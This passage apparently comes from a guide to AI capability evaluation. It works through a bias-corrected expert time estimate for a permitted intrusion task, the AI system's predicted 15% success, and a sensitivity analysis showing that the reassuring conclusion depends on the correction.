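| Evidence for correction | Ten permitted tasks that the same panel estimated in the same way before anyone timed them; bias factor 1.5 (90% range 1.1 to 2.0), standard deviation of errors 0.6 |
| Corrected estimate | 90 hours (90% range 32 to 253) |
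| Known gap | None of the ten tasks had active defenders |
| AI system's horizon | 12 hours at 50% on permitted intrusion tasks, with a slope of 0.6 |
| Predicted success | 15%, so the conclusion holds |
| If the time is halved to 45 hours | 24%, so the conclusion fails |
| If the time is doubled to 180 hours | 9%, so the conclusion holds |
| Switching value | 60 hours |

The corrected range is proportionally wider than the panel's own range because it accounts for both the panel's errors on the ten comparison tasks and the uncertainty in the bias factor.

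The switching value equals the panel's uncorrected estimate, so the reassuring conclusion depends entirely on the correction. Even if the correction is right on average, there is about a 26% chance that the true time is below 60 hours, without allowing for any error in the AI system's horizon. The evaluators could justifiably report that the system would probably fail, but not that its chance of success is safely below one in five.

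They could strengthen the result most by adding defenders to the test network and timing a few people there, because the ratio contributes more uncertainty than the measured time. Such a test is impossible for a weapons step. The published record for that step would give a code instead of the task description and would often have to leave the correction blank.
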